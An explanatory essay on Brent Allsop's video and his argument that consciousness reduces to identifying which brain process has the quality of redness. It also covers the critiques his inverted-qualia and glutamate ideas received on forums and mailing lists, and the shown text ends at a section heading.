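# Brent Allsop's video "Consciousness: Not a Hard Problem, Just a Color Problem"

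## What is the video, and how did it come to be made?

*Consciousness: Not a Hard Problem, Just a Color Problem* is an animated video, divided into chapters, about the nature of conscious experience. Brent Allsop, an American software engineer, began making it with collaborators in 2020 and published it on Canonizer, the opinion-survey website he founded. Allsop thinks the problem of consciousness, which many philosophers regard as unlike any other in science, comes down to a question that laboratory work could answer: which physical thing in the brain has the quality people experience when they see red? Once researchers know that, he expects the same approach to extend to the rest of consciousness. He made the same case in *Physicists Don't Understand Color* (2023), an article in the *Journal of NeuroPhilosophy* whose last line is almost identical to the video's title.

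### The ideas behind the title

The philosopher David Chalmers introduced the phrase "hard problem" in the mid-1990s to separate one question about consciousness from all the others, which he called easy. By easy, he meant that scientists know what an answer would look like even if finding it takes a century. Big Think's *The Mystery of Consciousness* (2025), a page for a public conversation with the neuroscientist Anil Seth, uses color as its example of an easy problem, because wavelengths, the retina and neural pathways could explain how people process it. The hard problem is why that processing should feel like anything. In a lecture at the University of Oxford (2024), Seth contrasted the "mess of complex stuff" inside our heads with "the redness of red, the sharpness of pain".

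Philosophers call these felt qualities qualia (singular "quale"). Keith Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, describes them as private, mental versions of the colors, sounds, smells and tastes that we attribute to things outside us, though he rejects this view. Philosophers still dispute whether qualia exist, and Allsop firmly believes they do.

Even a complete physical account of a brain state seems to leave out why being in that state feels the way it does. The philosopher Joseph Levine named this the "explanatory gap" in 1983. Allsop attributes much of this gap to language, since people have no words that would tell anyone else what their own experience of red is like.

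The other idea is inverted qualia. In *Spectrum inversion*, a chapter for a handbook on the philosophy of color, Ross illustrates it with two people looking at the same ripe strawberry. "Nonvert" experiences its color as most of us do, and "Invert" experiences it the way most of us experience the color of a ripe lime. Both grew up hearing strawberries called red, so both say "red", and ordinary conversation would never expose the difference. Allsop's stock sentence for this is "My redness is like your greenness, both of which we call red."

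That sentence uses his own vocabulary. In the article he uses "red" only for a property of objects, the one that makes a strawberry reflect light of about 650 nanometers. He uses "redness" for a property of a person's *knowledge* of red things, at the end of the chain that runs from the strawberry through the light and the eye into the brain. He calls language "qualia blind" if it has only one word for all of these. He uses the term constantly, and his main complaint about neuroscience is that its experiments are qualia blind too.

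### Canonizer and its camps

Allsop launched Canonizer in 2006, according to the biography published with his talk *All Spirit is Matter*. The site is a cross between a wiki and a survey. Each topic has a set of "camps", each made up of a written position and the people who have signed up to support it. A reader who dislikes a sentence in a camp's statement can propose a change. If existing supporters object, the reader can put the change in a competing camp and try to win people over there. Camps can also have sub-camps, whose supporters back the parent camp's statement and add claims of their own.

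Allsop wanted this to make expert opinion visible on subjects that people avoid arguing about. In *Ushering in the Millennium*, a talk introducing the site, he complained that fear of controversy stops people from discussing such subjects at all. A summary of the talk on the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Brent Allsop* page adds that users should be able to pick the experts they trust and see what those experts collectively think. (The association, which Allsop co-founded, brings together Latter-day Saints and others interested in using technology to extend human abilities. Much of the video's development took place on its mailing list.)

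In July 2012, Allsop wrote an open letter to Frankish and the philosopher Daniel Dennett titled *Currently leading "qualia" camp attacking Dennett's "mistake"* (Allsop, 2012). He reported that a new camp friendly to Dennett's ideas, Representational Functionalism, was gaining support quickly. Functionalists hold that something is a mental state because of what it does, regardless of what it is made of. The new camp still trailed Property Dualism, whose supporters hold that experience involves properties beyond the ordinary physical ones.

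By the time of the video, Allsop was emphasizing what the rival camps had in common. He pointed to a broader camp, Representational Qualia Theory, whose supporters agree that conscious knowledge is made of qualities such as redness, joined into a single experience. Its sub-camps disagree about what those qualities are. Allsop expects experiments to settle this by refuting all but one.

According to the 2023 article, more than 43 of 69 participants, or 63%, support Representational Qualia Theory. The article adds that even the supporters of Dennett's current theory place their camp under it, and cites a personal communication from Dennett.

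These numbers are weak evidence of expert opinion. Allsop calls the sample small, and its members chose to come to a site whose founder is the theory's most energetic advocate, rather than being drawn at random from philosophers or neuroscientists. Conventional polls have faults too. A post on the blog Conscious Entities, *Consciousness* (2019), criticized one survey of theories for offering respondents a very short list that left out illusionism, quantum theories and panpsychism. Canonizer avoids that fault because anyone can add a missing view, though this doesn't make its participants representative.

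It is also unclear what the 43 supporters agree on. In 2020 Allsop named among the supporters Dennett, the vision researcher Steven Lehar, the psychiatrist John Smythies and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff. Hameroff looks for consciousness in quantum processes inside neurons. Dennett, who died in 2024, spent decades arguing that qualia as philosophers usually define them do not exist. A statement both men could accept would have to be quite minimal, unless they read its key words differently. Allsop has said both that Dennett's supporters filed his theory under a heading and that Dennett endorsed the heading, but the first is a weaker claim.

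The counts could show whether people change their views over time. Allsop says he wants to track how well arguments and evidence convert people, and he mentions one supporter who abandoned a camp because of results from the Large Hadron Collider. In May 2020 he spoke of "40 or so experts" behind the theory, so it had gained perhaps only a handful of supporters by the time of the 2023 article. A revised version from September of that year, *Physicists Don't Yet Understand Color Qualities* (2023), repeats the figure of 43 of 69.

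The video was partly a way to collect signatures for Canonizer, which depends on people signing up. The article compares the site's camps to "a dynamic petition". Allsop hopes that with enough names on it, experimental scientists will notice and start looking for redness in the brain. He had also asked for signatures at the end of *All Spirit is Matter*, when he ran out of time and told the audience to go to Canonizer and sign. The video's more basic purpose was to get people to understand what they would be signing.

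### From a forum thread to a title

The earliest mention of the video, on 9 May 2020, shows that second need. Allsop had posted questions on the forum of the magazine *Philosophy Now* to lead readers toward Representational Qualia Theory, and they were being poorly received. In *Qualia Blindness* (2020), a thread where he debated Atla and other users, a user called Sculptor told him that questions asked without introduction, and with their main assumption unstated, were ambiguous at best. Allsop accepted the criticism, thanked Sculptor, tried to supply the missing background in a long post, and added, "We're starting a video that will also hopefully help to lay this groundwork."

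The video may have been further along than "starting" suggests. Later the same day, Allsop referred Sculptor to its "perception inverted" section, which he said illustrated a device in the optic nerve that swaps red and green signals. The written version had not persuaded Sculptor, who replied that Allsop was offering a solution where there was no problem.

The next dated version came nine months later. On 19 February 2021, Allsop (2021) told the Mormon Transhumanist Association's list in *Newest version of our video on conscoiusenss* (the spelling is his) that he and his collaborators had just released it, and asked for thoughts. Lincoln Cannon, another contributor to the list, replied within about twenty minutes that he had particularly enjoyed the segment from *The Wizard of Oz*. He didn't say why the video included it, but the film is an obvious choice for a video about color because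 it famously changes from sepia to Technicolor when the story moves from Kansas to Oz.

Cannon then suggested a simpler title, "Consciousness: not a hard problem, just a color problem." He also suggested moving the call to action, which asked viewers to take part on Canonizer, to the end, so that people could act on it without feeling they were missing the rest of the video. Finally, he said it should ask for one specific thing and explain exactly how to do it. The February version seems to have asked for participation partway through, in a way that Cannon, a sympathetic viewer, found too complicated.

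Allsop's reply dealt only with the title. He thought they would switch to Cannon's version, but he had avoided anything like it until then because, in rigorous language, consciousness isn't a color problem at all. Color, he wrote, is a matter of which light things reflect, and science already knows about that. Nobody knows the quality of the experience, so the accurate phrase would be "colorness problem". He predicted, "Lots of anti qualia people are going to say we are idiots". But if he was willing to say "intrinsic color", which also avoids the ugly word "colorness", he thought he might as well say "color". He ended by asking the rest of the list for better ideas, less than an hour after his announcement.

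Allsop considers the video's title loose because it uses one word, "color," where his theory requires two. He accuses everyone else of the same looseness. A viewer who takes "color" in the physicist's sense will think the title is wrong, since that is the part of the subject with the fewest mysteries left. Allsop accepted this to have a phrase people could remember. That was probably the right decision for a video, though the title invites the confusion the video is meant to clear up.

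Work on the video continued after it was named. Allsop (2021) wrote in *New simulation and new god argument chapter for our video* on 17 May 2021 that the Global Center for Religious Research was interested in presenting it at a conference on the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our world is a computer simulation. The center had asked for an extra chapter relating Representational Qualia Theory to that hypothesis and to the New God Argument. As presented in the draft narration, the argument is that whoever runs such a simulation would fit the definition of God. Allsop invited the list to improve the script "in the next day or so", before the chapter was made into video.

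The new chapter began on page 47 of a shared working document. The page number is a poor guide to length, because the document mixed narration, on-screen text and clickable references, each in its own color. Cannon again sent edits. He softened "would fit the definition of God" to "may fit", and he replaced a clumsy line about God and suffering with a neutral reference to the problem of evil, to be fair to more than one point of view. Allsop made both changes within twenty minutes.

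The correspondence contains little about the production beyond this open way of working. Allsop says "we" throughout but doesn't say who did the animation or narration. He copied the May message to a Jim Bennett without explaining Bennett's role. He also doesn't give a running time, a full list of chapters or any viewing figures.

By 2023 Allsop was citing the finished chapters in other arguments. That March, in *What is Consciousness?* (2023), a thread on the mailing list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group, he directed a correspondent to a point two minutes into the chapter "Perceiving a Strawberry" where, he said, a single pixel on the strawberry's surface changes from redness to greenness. He asked what a neuroscientist would see in the brain when that happened. Two weeks later, in *Why stop at glutamate?* (2023), he used Cannon's full title, called the work "videos", and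 asked whether anyone on the list had watched them.

He never quite settled on the word "color", though. The September 2023 revision of his article changed the abstract to call consciousness a "color quality problem" but left "color problem" in the last line. In July 2025, Allsop (2025) dropped color altogether in *Chat GPT easily gets qualities and can probably describes them better than I do*, writing that the hard problem "is just a quality problem". This is closer to what he had meant all along, since he used redness as an example to stand for warmth, smells, tastes and emotions as well. He was still taking his work to specialists that year, when the University of Arizona's *TSC 2025 Presenter Index* (2025) listed him, under Canonizer's name, as a presenter at the Science of Consciousness conference.

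## How does the video argue that consciousness is a color problem?

Allsop starts from an ordinary act of seeing and asks which part of it has the redness. *Physicists Don't Understand Color* gives the fullest version of the argument, and his remarks about the video link some of its steps to particular scenes.

1. Seeing a strawberry is a chain of causes and effects. The surface reflects light, the light lands on the retina, a signal travels along the optic nerve, and the brain ends up with knowledge of the strawberry. This step comes from the article, though a chapter called "Perceiving a Strawberry" very likely covers it too.
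2. An inverter, a device that swaps red and green, changes the experience wherever in the chain it sits. Behind the retina, it makes the strawberry look green while red light is still landing on the eye. By Allsop's account, the video's "perception inverted" section illustrates this step.
3. Redness therefore belongs to the last link in the chain, the person's knowledge of the strawberry. Allsop states this outright in the article. The evidence for the video is indirect: he describes the pixel that changes color in "Perceiving a Strawberry" as part of our experience in the brain.
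4. So something in the brain has the redness quality. Scientists may already have a description of it somewhere among their descriptions of neurons and chemicals, but nobody knows which description it is. This comes from the article. His question about the pixel scene makes the same point, but it may not be part of the video's narration.
5. Finding the match would give people a dictionary between physical descriptions and experiences, and the same method would then work for other qualia. The dictionary comes from the article. The video's title has the conclusion.

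### Moving the inverter

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which is easiest to follow in *All Spirit is Matter*, where Allsop showed the audience three people looking at the same strawberry.

| Person | Inverter | Light on the retina | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Red | Redness |
| B | A phone app, in front of the eye | Green | Greenness |
| C | Rewiring just behind the retina | Red | Greenness |

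B views the strawberry on a phone screen that swaps the colors. (Allsop was already using the inverted phone screen in May 2020, while people were arguing with him about the video.) This case proves little on its own, since a physicist can reply that the strawberry looks green to B because green light is entering B's eyes. That reply doesn't work for C, whose eyes receive the same light as A's but who has B's experience. Dreams are a simpler example of the same point, since people dream in color without any light.

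Nobody has built such a device, and Allsop knows that the wiring is not so simple. In *Theoretical Breakthrough?*, a message to the Extropians' list, Allsop (2017) used a simplified world for explanation, where "red and green signals in the optic nerve" can easily be swapped. The thought experiment requires only that a change behind the eye could change how things look, so the wiring doesn't have to be realistic.

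If that is possible, the light reaching the eye can't determine which quality a person experiences. The third step goes further by assuming that some link in the chain must have the property of redness, so if the strawberry and the light don't have it, the knowledge does. Someone who doubts that anything has such a property could accept every row of the table without accepting this step.

Allsop thinks the chain has to end in a real quality because otherwise nothing would give the word "red" its meaning. In his 2020 debate with Atla and other forum users, he traced red through a digital camera. Light becomes a state of the detector, then voltages on sixteen wires, then a value the processor looks up, then light again on the screen. Each stage stands for red only because something else interprets it that way. A preschool teacher ends this series of interpretations by holding up a red crayon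 and saying "that is red."

A and C could look at the same crayon, though, and learn the same word for different experiences. In the article, Allsop instead uses the red *knowledge* in somebody's head as the example that defines the word. A teacher can't show that knowledge to a class, so Allsop wants neuroscientists to find it.

### What would change in the brain?

"Perceiving a Strawberry" narrows the search to a single pixel. If that spot on the strawberry changes from redness to greenness, something in the viewer's brain must change too.

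Rafal Smigrodzki, another member of the Extropians' list, answered Allsop by recalling research that found a sheet of cortex tiled with hundreds of little color wheels, in which different neurons respond to different colors. A couple of neurons in one wheel would fire differently, he said, and the change would spread to higher areas of the cortex. Allsop was delighted, and he thought this was just how Steven Lehar had proposed that color knowledge works. But he complained that this research was qualia blind too. It showed which neurons respond to red light, and he wanted to know which thing in the brain is redness.

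Allsop's example of what redness could be is glutamate, a neurotransmitter, which is a chemical that neurons use to signal to each other. In his 2015 talk *Detecting Qualia*, he imagined a world with only three colors and one neurotransmitter for each. In this world, glutamate has the redness quality, glycine has greenness and aspartate has whiteness. When people there look at a strawberry, their brains release glutamate, and their experience of red consists of that glutamate.

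Allsop also uses the three-color world to explain why surgeons don't find redness when they open a skull. In that world, glutamate has the redness quality, but a pile of it reflects white light. An observer's brain therefore represents the pile with aspartate, so it looks white and the observer can't tell that it has the redness quality. Looking at a thing shows people only the quality their own brains use to represent it. For Allsop, the only way to know the quality of the glutamate itself is to have it as part of one's own experience, which he calls direct apprehension.

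The strawberry produces glutamate in the brain of A, who has ordinary vision, and glycine in the brain of C, who has the rewired eye. Its leaves do the reverse. If glutamate has the same quality in everyone, A can tell C "my redness is like your greenness", and the sentence has a physical meaning that a laboratory could check. Under Allsop's test, if anyone experiences redness without glutamate, the hypothesis is false and researchers move on to the next candidate. In the 2020 thread he set a stricter test, requiring that people experience redness always *and only* with glutamate.

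Allsop doesn't believe that glutamate is redness. In *Physicists Don't Understand Color* he calls the idea "probably an overly simplistic hypothesis", if only because there are so many shades of red, and says he uses it because it would be easy to refute. Correspondents spent so long attacking the chemistry, partly by imagining neurons that fired just as before with their chemicals swapped, that by 2017 he had started writing "not glutamate" instead, as a placeholder for whatever experiments eventually find. He told one correspondent, who thought of knowledge as a process and not a thing, to read the phrase as the process of knowing redness.

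This makes the argument much harder to refute, since ruling out any one candidate leaves the others. Allsop still insists that *something* in the brain behaves as it does because of its redness. He thinks the quality affects what happens in the brain rather than merely accompanying it.

### Why scanners miss it

If the difference between A and C is physical, a good enough brain scanner should detect it. To explain why scanners haven't, Allsop discusses experiments in which researchers reconstruct what people are seeing from recordings of their brain activity.

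Allsop had contacted the neuroscientist Jack Gallant, who was producing such reconstructions of films his subjects watched in a scanner. He asked where the colors came from. According to Allsop, Gallant first replied that they had "just false-colored it", using the colors of the original film.

Allsop then moves the experiment to the three-color world and gives the researchers a scanner that can detect glutamate and glycine. They calibrate it on A while A watches a film of a strawberry. The strawberry is red and A's brain produces glutamate, so they color glutamate red. Then they calibrate it on C, whose brain produces glycine for the same strawberry, and color glycine red. Both reconstructions show a red strawberry with green leaves. The scanner detects the difference between the two brains, but the calibration removes it from the reconstructions.

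This is a good point, whatever redness turns out to be. A researcher who fits each person's brain activity to the picture on the screen will recover the picture but learn nothing about whether two people experience it differently. Still, skipping the correction would reveal only that A and C differ, not which of them had redness.

Allsop proposes doing this in much the same way that the Rosetta Stone was deciphered. Researchers would compare the uncorrected physical data from many brains, including those of people with various kinds of color blindness, and look for overlapping patterns. If they showed people shiny red things and shiny green things, whatever stayed the same in the brain could be the shininess, and whatever changed could be the color. He admits that this won't be easy.

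### The robot that knows the word

A figure in the article, showing two people and a robot, sums up what Allsop thinks separates minds from computers. One person represents red things with redness, the other with greenness, and the robot with the word "red". Each person's experience is like something, though the two experiences differ. The robot has a label, which it needs a dictionary to interpret. In the September 2023 revision, Allsop added a third person who represents red things with another quality.

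Allsop allows that a robot could tell whether a strawberry is ready to pick as well as a person can, but it would do so differently. A computer's processor loads and compares a few values at a time, working through every pixel of the strawberry very quickly. What the values are physically made of doesn't affect the result. Allsop thinks that in a brain, all the pixels are present together as qualities, and something joins them into one experience so that the person is aware of each in relation to the rest. He calls this joining "computational binding". He defines consciousness as elemental qualities, such as redness and greenness, united by this binding.

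Allsop concludes that today's computers, including chatbots, are not conscious. In July 2025 he wrote that he couldn't imagine a voltage having any phenomenal quality, and that nobody building a language model selects qualities to represent information. He thinks an engineer could in principle build a conscious machine out of the right qualities. Stathis Papaioannou, a longtime correspondent, asked how Allsop knows that parts of a computer don't have qualities of their own if a chemical in the brain can be redness. Allsop replied that ordinary cause and effect between components can't produce direct awareness of two colors together.

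That reply depends on his view of binding, and he has identified neither the mechanism of binding nor redness. In the article, he expects people to use the finished dictionary to find out which systems are conscious and what they are like, so his verdict on voltages is a guess until the dictionary exists.

### Three ways to compare experiences

Qualia are often described as ineffable, meaning that nobody can put them into words. Allsop calls overcoming this "effing the ineffable" and distinguishes three forms of it by how much each relies on assumption.

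The weak form is the dictionary method. Once researchers know what redness is, they can look for it in other people's brains and report who has it when looking at a strawberry. Allsop acknowledges that this has to assume that the same stuff, behaving in the same way, has the same quality in everyone.

In the stronger form, a person experiences something new. Suppose researchers find a substance with a quality that nobody has ever experienced, which they call "grue". They add the substance to a volunteer's brain, bind it into the volunteer's experience and throw a switch, and the volunteer finds out what grue is like. In *Detecting Qualia*, Allsop gave the more realistic example of tetrachromats, people with a fourth primary color. To learn what that color is like, most people would need both the thing that has the quality and the means to be aware of it added to their brains.

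The strongest form joins two brains. Each half of the brain holds half of a person's visual knowledge, and a bundle of fibers called the corpus callosum connects the halves so that the person sees one scene. Allsop imagines an artificial bundle that would connect two people in the same way. He calls it a "neural ponytail", after the braids that the aliens in the film *Avatar* use to connect with other creatures. If A and C faced each other and joined up, each would also see what was behind them through the other's eyes, with the reds and greens of that half swapped. They wouldn't have to infer that their qualities differed, because both sets would be in one experience, just as anyone can see a red strawberry and a green leaf at once. Allsop says that this kind of awareness can't be mistaken. He told the forum in 2020 that it would even refute solipsism, the idea that only one's own mind exists.

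Allsop credits the idea to the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran. In their 1997 paper *Three Laws of Qualia*, Ramachandran and Hirstein asked readers to imagine being a scientist who understands color vision completely but is color-blind. The scientist's eyes have no working cone cells, but the color-processing parts of the brain are intact. A person with normal color vision can't explain red to this scientist, because words can't convey the experience. So the scientist instead runs a cable of neurons from the other person's V4, a visual area of the cortex, to the same area in their own brain. Ramachandran and Hirstein suggested that the scientist might then see color.

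That cable is closer to Allsop's stronger form than to his strongest, because it gives the scientist a new experience but they have no colors of their own to compare it with. In a footnote, Ramachandran and Hirstein imagine a case closer to the ponytail. They would numb a person's corpus callosum at birth, show colors only to the right half of the brain, and let the numbness wear off at age twenty-one to see whether the left half begins to experience them.

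They were also less interested than Allsop in whether one person's red is another person's green. They thought scientists should set that doubt aside, along with the possibility that we are all dreaming, even though nobody can rule out either with complete logical certainty. Allsop thinks the color question is the one scientists should be asking, and he wants to answer it by joining brains.

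## What did viewers and critics object to?

Hardly anyone seems to have responded to the video in public. Searches for its title turn up no YouTube comments, reviews or academic citations. When Allsop announced the February 2021 version to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's list, only Cannon replied, with the advice that gave the video its name. The other responses come from forums and mailing lists where Allsop was already arguing for his theory. The lack of responses doesn't mean that people disliked the video or that few watched it, since viewers could watch it on Canonizer, which hosts it, without commenting anywhere.

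Most critics were responding to the theory and may never have seen the video, but two exchanges concern its images. Skepdick, a user of the *Philosophy Now* forum, criticized a screenshot from it, and Rafal Smigrodzki answered a question about the pixel in "Perceiving a Strawberry". There may be a third. In April 2023 Henry Rivera wrote in *Symbol Grounding* (2023), a long thread on the Extropians' list, that he "really liked that video about the red strawberries". Allsop took this as a compliment to "Perceiving a Strawberry". But Rivera also said he was curious to get Allsop's response, which would be odd if Allsop had made the video, so he may have meant someone else's video.

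### Does the inverter only change the input?

In the thread where Allsop was debating Atla and others, Skepdick began by asking, in a fairly friendly way, what problem all the new vocabulary was supposed to address. Allsop answered, "I just want to know the intrinsic color of things." By the end of May 2020 the two were arguing about inverters.

Skepdick held that light of 622 to 780 nm causes redness and light of 495 to 570 nm causes greenness. Allsop said that an inverter spliced into the optic nerve would refute this. Skepdick replied that the inverter replaces the red light with green light, so the person sees green, as the wavelength theory predicts. Skepdick said the screenshot showed only that people experience whatever the inverter displays. Skepdick compared the device to a man-in-the-middle attack, in which a hacker intercepts a message and passes on an altered one, and argued that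 an experimenter who adds such a device is no longer keeping everything else equal.

Skepdick is right about the phone screen, and Allsop (2023) later allows the physicist the same explanation for colored glasses and cameras. But Skepdick treated an inverter in the optic nerve as if it worked the same way, even though it leaves the light on the retina red. The comparison with hacking helps Allsop here, because someone who receives an altered message acts on the message they receive, regardless of what the sender wrote.

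Skepdick could still say that red light *ordinarily* causes redness in a person whose wiring nobody has altered, just as a light switch turns on a lamp even though an electrician could rewire it. The inverter is compatible with that claim, and Allsop has no reason to deny it. But it does count against the idea he was attacking, that redness is a property of the light.

Allsop also asked about people who dream of girls in red dresses, and about a brain in a vat that receives the same scene from a computer. Neither case involves any light. Skepdick answered that these people are recalling redness from memory, much as a computer retrieves stored data. This may well explain the colors in dreams, but it implies that redness can occur without red light, and memories are in the brain, where Allsop says redness is. It also doesn't cover a brain that has always been in the vat and has no earlier redness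 to recall. That case is imaginary, though, so it can't count for much against a theory about how real people see.

The Illusions Index's *Grey strawberries* gives a real example in pictures by Akiyoshi Kitaoka that people see as partly red although they contain no red pixels. Gray pixels on a screen give off some red light, mixed with green and blue, so the illusion is less extreme than a dream. Still, it shows that the light from one spot doesn't determine the color a person sees there, and the demonstration doesn't require rewiring an optic nerve. Such illusions have led some philosophers to conclude that people are directly aware of something mental, which is close to Allsop's view. Others agree that the gray strawberry looks red but don't conclude that anything is red.

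### Is there a problem to solve?

Sculptor responded to Allsop's forum posts, on the day Allsop first mentioned the video, by complaining that he had a solution without a problem. Sculptor held that redness is a perceived quality that occurs in the brain after light hits the eye and a signal travels there. On this view, people can agree about redness when they look at the same object because they have nearly the same senses. Sculptor also held that a crayon can't be red because it only reflects certain wavelengths.

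Allsop replied that this leaves "red" undefined, because each stage of perception then represents red to the next stage, as in a digital camera. Sculptor pointed out that people had redness long before they had cameras. Allsop asked, "Who's redness is this?" and brought up someone with an inverter in the optic nerve.

The two disagreed less than it seemed, since both put redness in the brain. Allsop also overstated the difficulty of defining "red". People learn the word from crayons and strawberries and use it without trouble, even if their private experiences differ. Sculptor thought that possibility wasn't worth considering because people share the same senses, but had just mentioned that color blindness gives different people different sensations. Allsop therefore had reason to ask whose redness they were discussing, though his question doesn't establish that inversions happen.

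He then told Sculptor that he would consider Representational Qualia Theory falsified if Sculptor could name something intrinsically red and defend the answer. Taken literally, this is a strange test, because the theory's supporters believe that something *is* intrinsically red and would welcome a good answer. Perhaps he meant something outside the brain. Either way, Sculptor had just denied that crayons are intrinsically red and had no reason to look for something else that was.

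Another user, RCSaunders, rejected qualia as a made-up concept and said that looking for perceived qualities in the brain is like studying a television's electronics and mistaking them for the picture. Without addressing the comparison, Allsop invited RCSaunders to record the view in a competing camp on Canonizer and asked whether Dennett's theory appealed. This was a poor answer, because RCSaunders had just called it absurd to settle truth by academic consensus. The television comparison also has a weakness, because someone has to watch a television and RCSaunders didn't say who or what watches the brain.

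### The pixel in the brain

Smigrodzki's reply about the pixel included the color wheels that pleased Allsop, but it also gave a role to higher areas of the cortex. Smigrodzki described the wheels as holding the cortex's estimate of what light a surface reflects, which the higher areas use to make conscious color perception possible. He thought the pixel's wheel and these areas would keep activating each other for as long as the viewer paid attention to the pixel. He also warned that the brain represents color at several levels, in different and complementary ways.

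Allsop pictured a simpler arrangement than Smigrodzki's, with one wheel in the primary visual cortex for each point on the retina, turning between glutamate for redness and glycine for greenness. But Smigrodzki had placed his wheels in the fusiform gyrus, well beyond the primary visual cortex. The neurons in Smigrodzki's wheels differ in which colors they respond to, and he hadn't mentioned any difference in their chemicals. If experience also depends on a loop between the wheel and higher brain areas, the pixel's redness may not be in any one place.

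Allsop had a better point when he called the research qualia blind. The researchers labeled neurons by the light that made them fire. As with the calibrated scanner, they would therefore miss an inverter in someone's optic nerve unless they compared that person's map with everyone else's.

It is unclear which video Rivera had watched, but he also suggested that color might be the wrong simple example because how a color looks depends on context. People see objects as keeping roughly the same color when the lighting changes, and he thought this had been more useful to our ancestors than accuracy. This tendency is why the gray strawberries look red. The scene with the pixel makes it seem that colors can change one at a time, but in ordinary vision, changing a spot's surroundings can alter how it looks even when the spot itself stays the same. The spot can still have a quality, but that quality's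 physical counterpart is harder to find.

### Why look for a chemical?

In April 2023 Jason Resch asked Allsop why he expected to find redness in molecules. Resch listed eighteen levels of activity in the brain, from the whole organ through networks, neurons and proteins to quantum fields, and pointed out that all of them are physical. If a molecule is ultimately a pattern of activity in quantum fields, so is the processing in the visual cortex. He saw no reason to consider the molecule a candidate for redness but not the processing.

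Allsop conceded most of this, writing that "any and all possible levels are viable". He did rule out brain modules and anything larger, because he said our visual knowledge has thousands of points and any one of them can change color alone. That reason is weak, because a single module could hold many points of color, just as a memory chip holds many values and can change one without changing the rest. And if redness could be a pattern of activity in a network, the material might not matter, as functionalists have long argued.

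Giovanni Santostasi, another member of the list, who has worked in neuroscience, wrote that color "most certainly doesn't depend" on a particular substance such as glutamate. Neurons communicate in trains of electrical spikes. The spikes can't jump the small gap that usually separates one neuron from the next, so the first neuron releases a chemical that crosses the gap and sets off an electrical signal on the other side. Santostasi saw the chemical as a carrier, with no redness or sadness of its own. A critic in *Quantum consciousness, quantum mysticism, and transhumanist engineering*, a thread from before the video, had made the same point, arguing that a scientist watching glutamate cross the gap would see only that it makes the next neuron fire.

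Santostasi looked for a case that might favor Allsop, and the closest he found was depression, which doctors treat with drugs that raise serotonin levels. But even for depression, he said, several different drugs work, they take a long time, and some patients get worse.

This is a convincing argument against the glutamate hypothesis, because neurons all over the brain release glutamate whatever color a person is looking at. But Allsop had never believed that hypothesis. Resch had also argued that physics describes only how things behave, so behavior is all that distinguishes glutamate from glycine. Allsop replied that we also have subjective access to some physical things, and that glutamate "(or something)" behaves as it does because of the quality we experience.

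By then people on the list were losing patience. Allsop had called his question "elementary school level", and Stuart LaForge told him to ask elementary school children. Allsop replied that the children were saying to plug things into the brain until you find the one with redness. He asked how functionalists would test their own claims about color qualities.

Santostasi thought they already had. He compared color to flight, which depends on aerodynamics and not on feathers, and listed research on artificial vision, including implants that bypass the eye and optic nerve and send signals straight to the visual cortex. He said the people who build these devices never talk about a redness quality.

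The implants are evidence that people can have visual experiences without using their eyes, which is consistent with Allsop's view. The electrodes stimulate living cortex, whose neurons still release their usual chemicals, so the chemicals could still matter. Santostasi also cited artificial visual systems for robots, which have no neurotransmitters, but nobody knows whether those systems experience color.

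Allsop tried to reconcile the two sides by saying that they accepted the same facts but valued different parts of them. He quoted Santostasi's remark that functionalists care about the association, "not how it feels to have the redness experience". Resch objected that functionalists don't deny qualia or say how important qualia are.

The two were still debating in July 2025. In *Where is Consciousness?*, Resch (2025) thought Allsop's view had changed and asked whether he now believed that what mattered was glutamate's role in the process. Allsop replied that behavior matters but "it isn't all there is".

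### A thousand people and a red square

Santostasi's most useful contribution was an experiment. Allsop had asked him whether an observer with models of one person's redness and greenness could find that another person's redness matched the model of greenness. Santostasi replied that he wanted to discuss something researchers could actually do.

They would show 1,000 people a large red square and measure their brain activity, preferably with both fMRI, which tracks blood flow, and EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. They could also measure neurotransmitter levels or record from fine electrodes in the brain. Then they would repeat this with a green square. Suppose region A responds mostly to red and region B mostly to green. Plotting each person's activity in A against their activity in B should give two clusters, one per color, with perhaps a little overlap. The researchers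 could then test new people and use the plot to guess which color each was seeing.

Suppose subject 1359 looks at the red square and the result falls in the middle of the green cluster, even after the researchers check and recalibrate their equipment. Santostasi thought a rare condition might have changed the subject's wiring so that red input produces a green pattern. He said scientists usually discard such outliers, but that studying one would be valid. He also wanted to stimulate the brain regions directly to find out whether their activity causes the experience or merely accompanies it. He had used this approach in sleep research, where he and his colleagues altered people's slow brain waves with bursts of noise to see whether their memory improved.

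Allsop doesn't seem to have replied to this post, which is a pity, because the experiment fixes the fault he finds in brain scanning. The researchers use one map for everyone instead of calibrating the scanner to each person, so an inversion behind the eye could show up. Subject 1359 is much like the person in Allsop's table with the rewired retina.

The experiment might not work as neatly as Santostasi described. He predicted the clusters from experience with similar studies, which weren't necessarily about color. If Smigrodzki's wheels are typical, red and green neurons lie less than a millimeter apart, and ordinary fMRI would blur them together, though implanted electrodes might not. In the earlier thread on quantum consciousness, Ben Zaiboc had pointed out that a huge variety of brain states lead people to say they see a red ball. He also wondered how a test for blueness would apply to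 people whose language has one word for blue and green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* similarly caution that people with inverted qualia might name or sort colors differently, but so subtly that we couldn't know whether inversion ever occurs.

Allsop and Santostasi could still disagree even if the result were perfect. To conclude that subject 1359 experiences greenness, the researchers would have to assume that the same pattern of activity feels the same in everyone. Allsop's weak form of "effing the ineffable" requires a similar assumption, that the same material feels the same in everyone.

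*Quantitative Qualia and the Science of Redness* (LaForge, June 2025) describes a study that compared people's experiences of color without scanning their brains. The researchers asked 426 people with typical color vision and 257 color-blind people to rate the similarity of pairs of colors from a set of 93. A computer program then aligned the ratings without information about which colors they referred to. The maps it produced were similar within each group but differed between the groups. LaForge thought the study would interest Allsop because he likes both qualia and surveys, and Resch forwarded it to him.

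The ratings are good evidence that typical and color-blind people organize colors differently. It is harder to tell from them whether my redness is like your greenness, because they record only how colors compare with one another. Two people whose redness and greenness were swapped could still agree that a strawberry looks nothing like a lime, and if they agreed about every other pair, their maps would match.

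## Would finding what redness is solve the hard problem?

If researchers found a brain process that occurs whenever anyone experiences redness and never otherwise, Allsop would have the result he wants. He would say the rest of consciousness was now a matter of filling in the dictionary, but Chalmers would say the hard problem remained.

### What would a perfect match explain?

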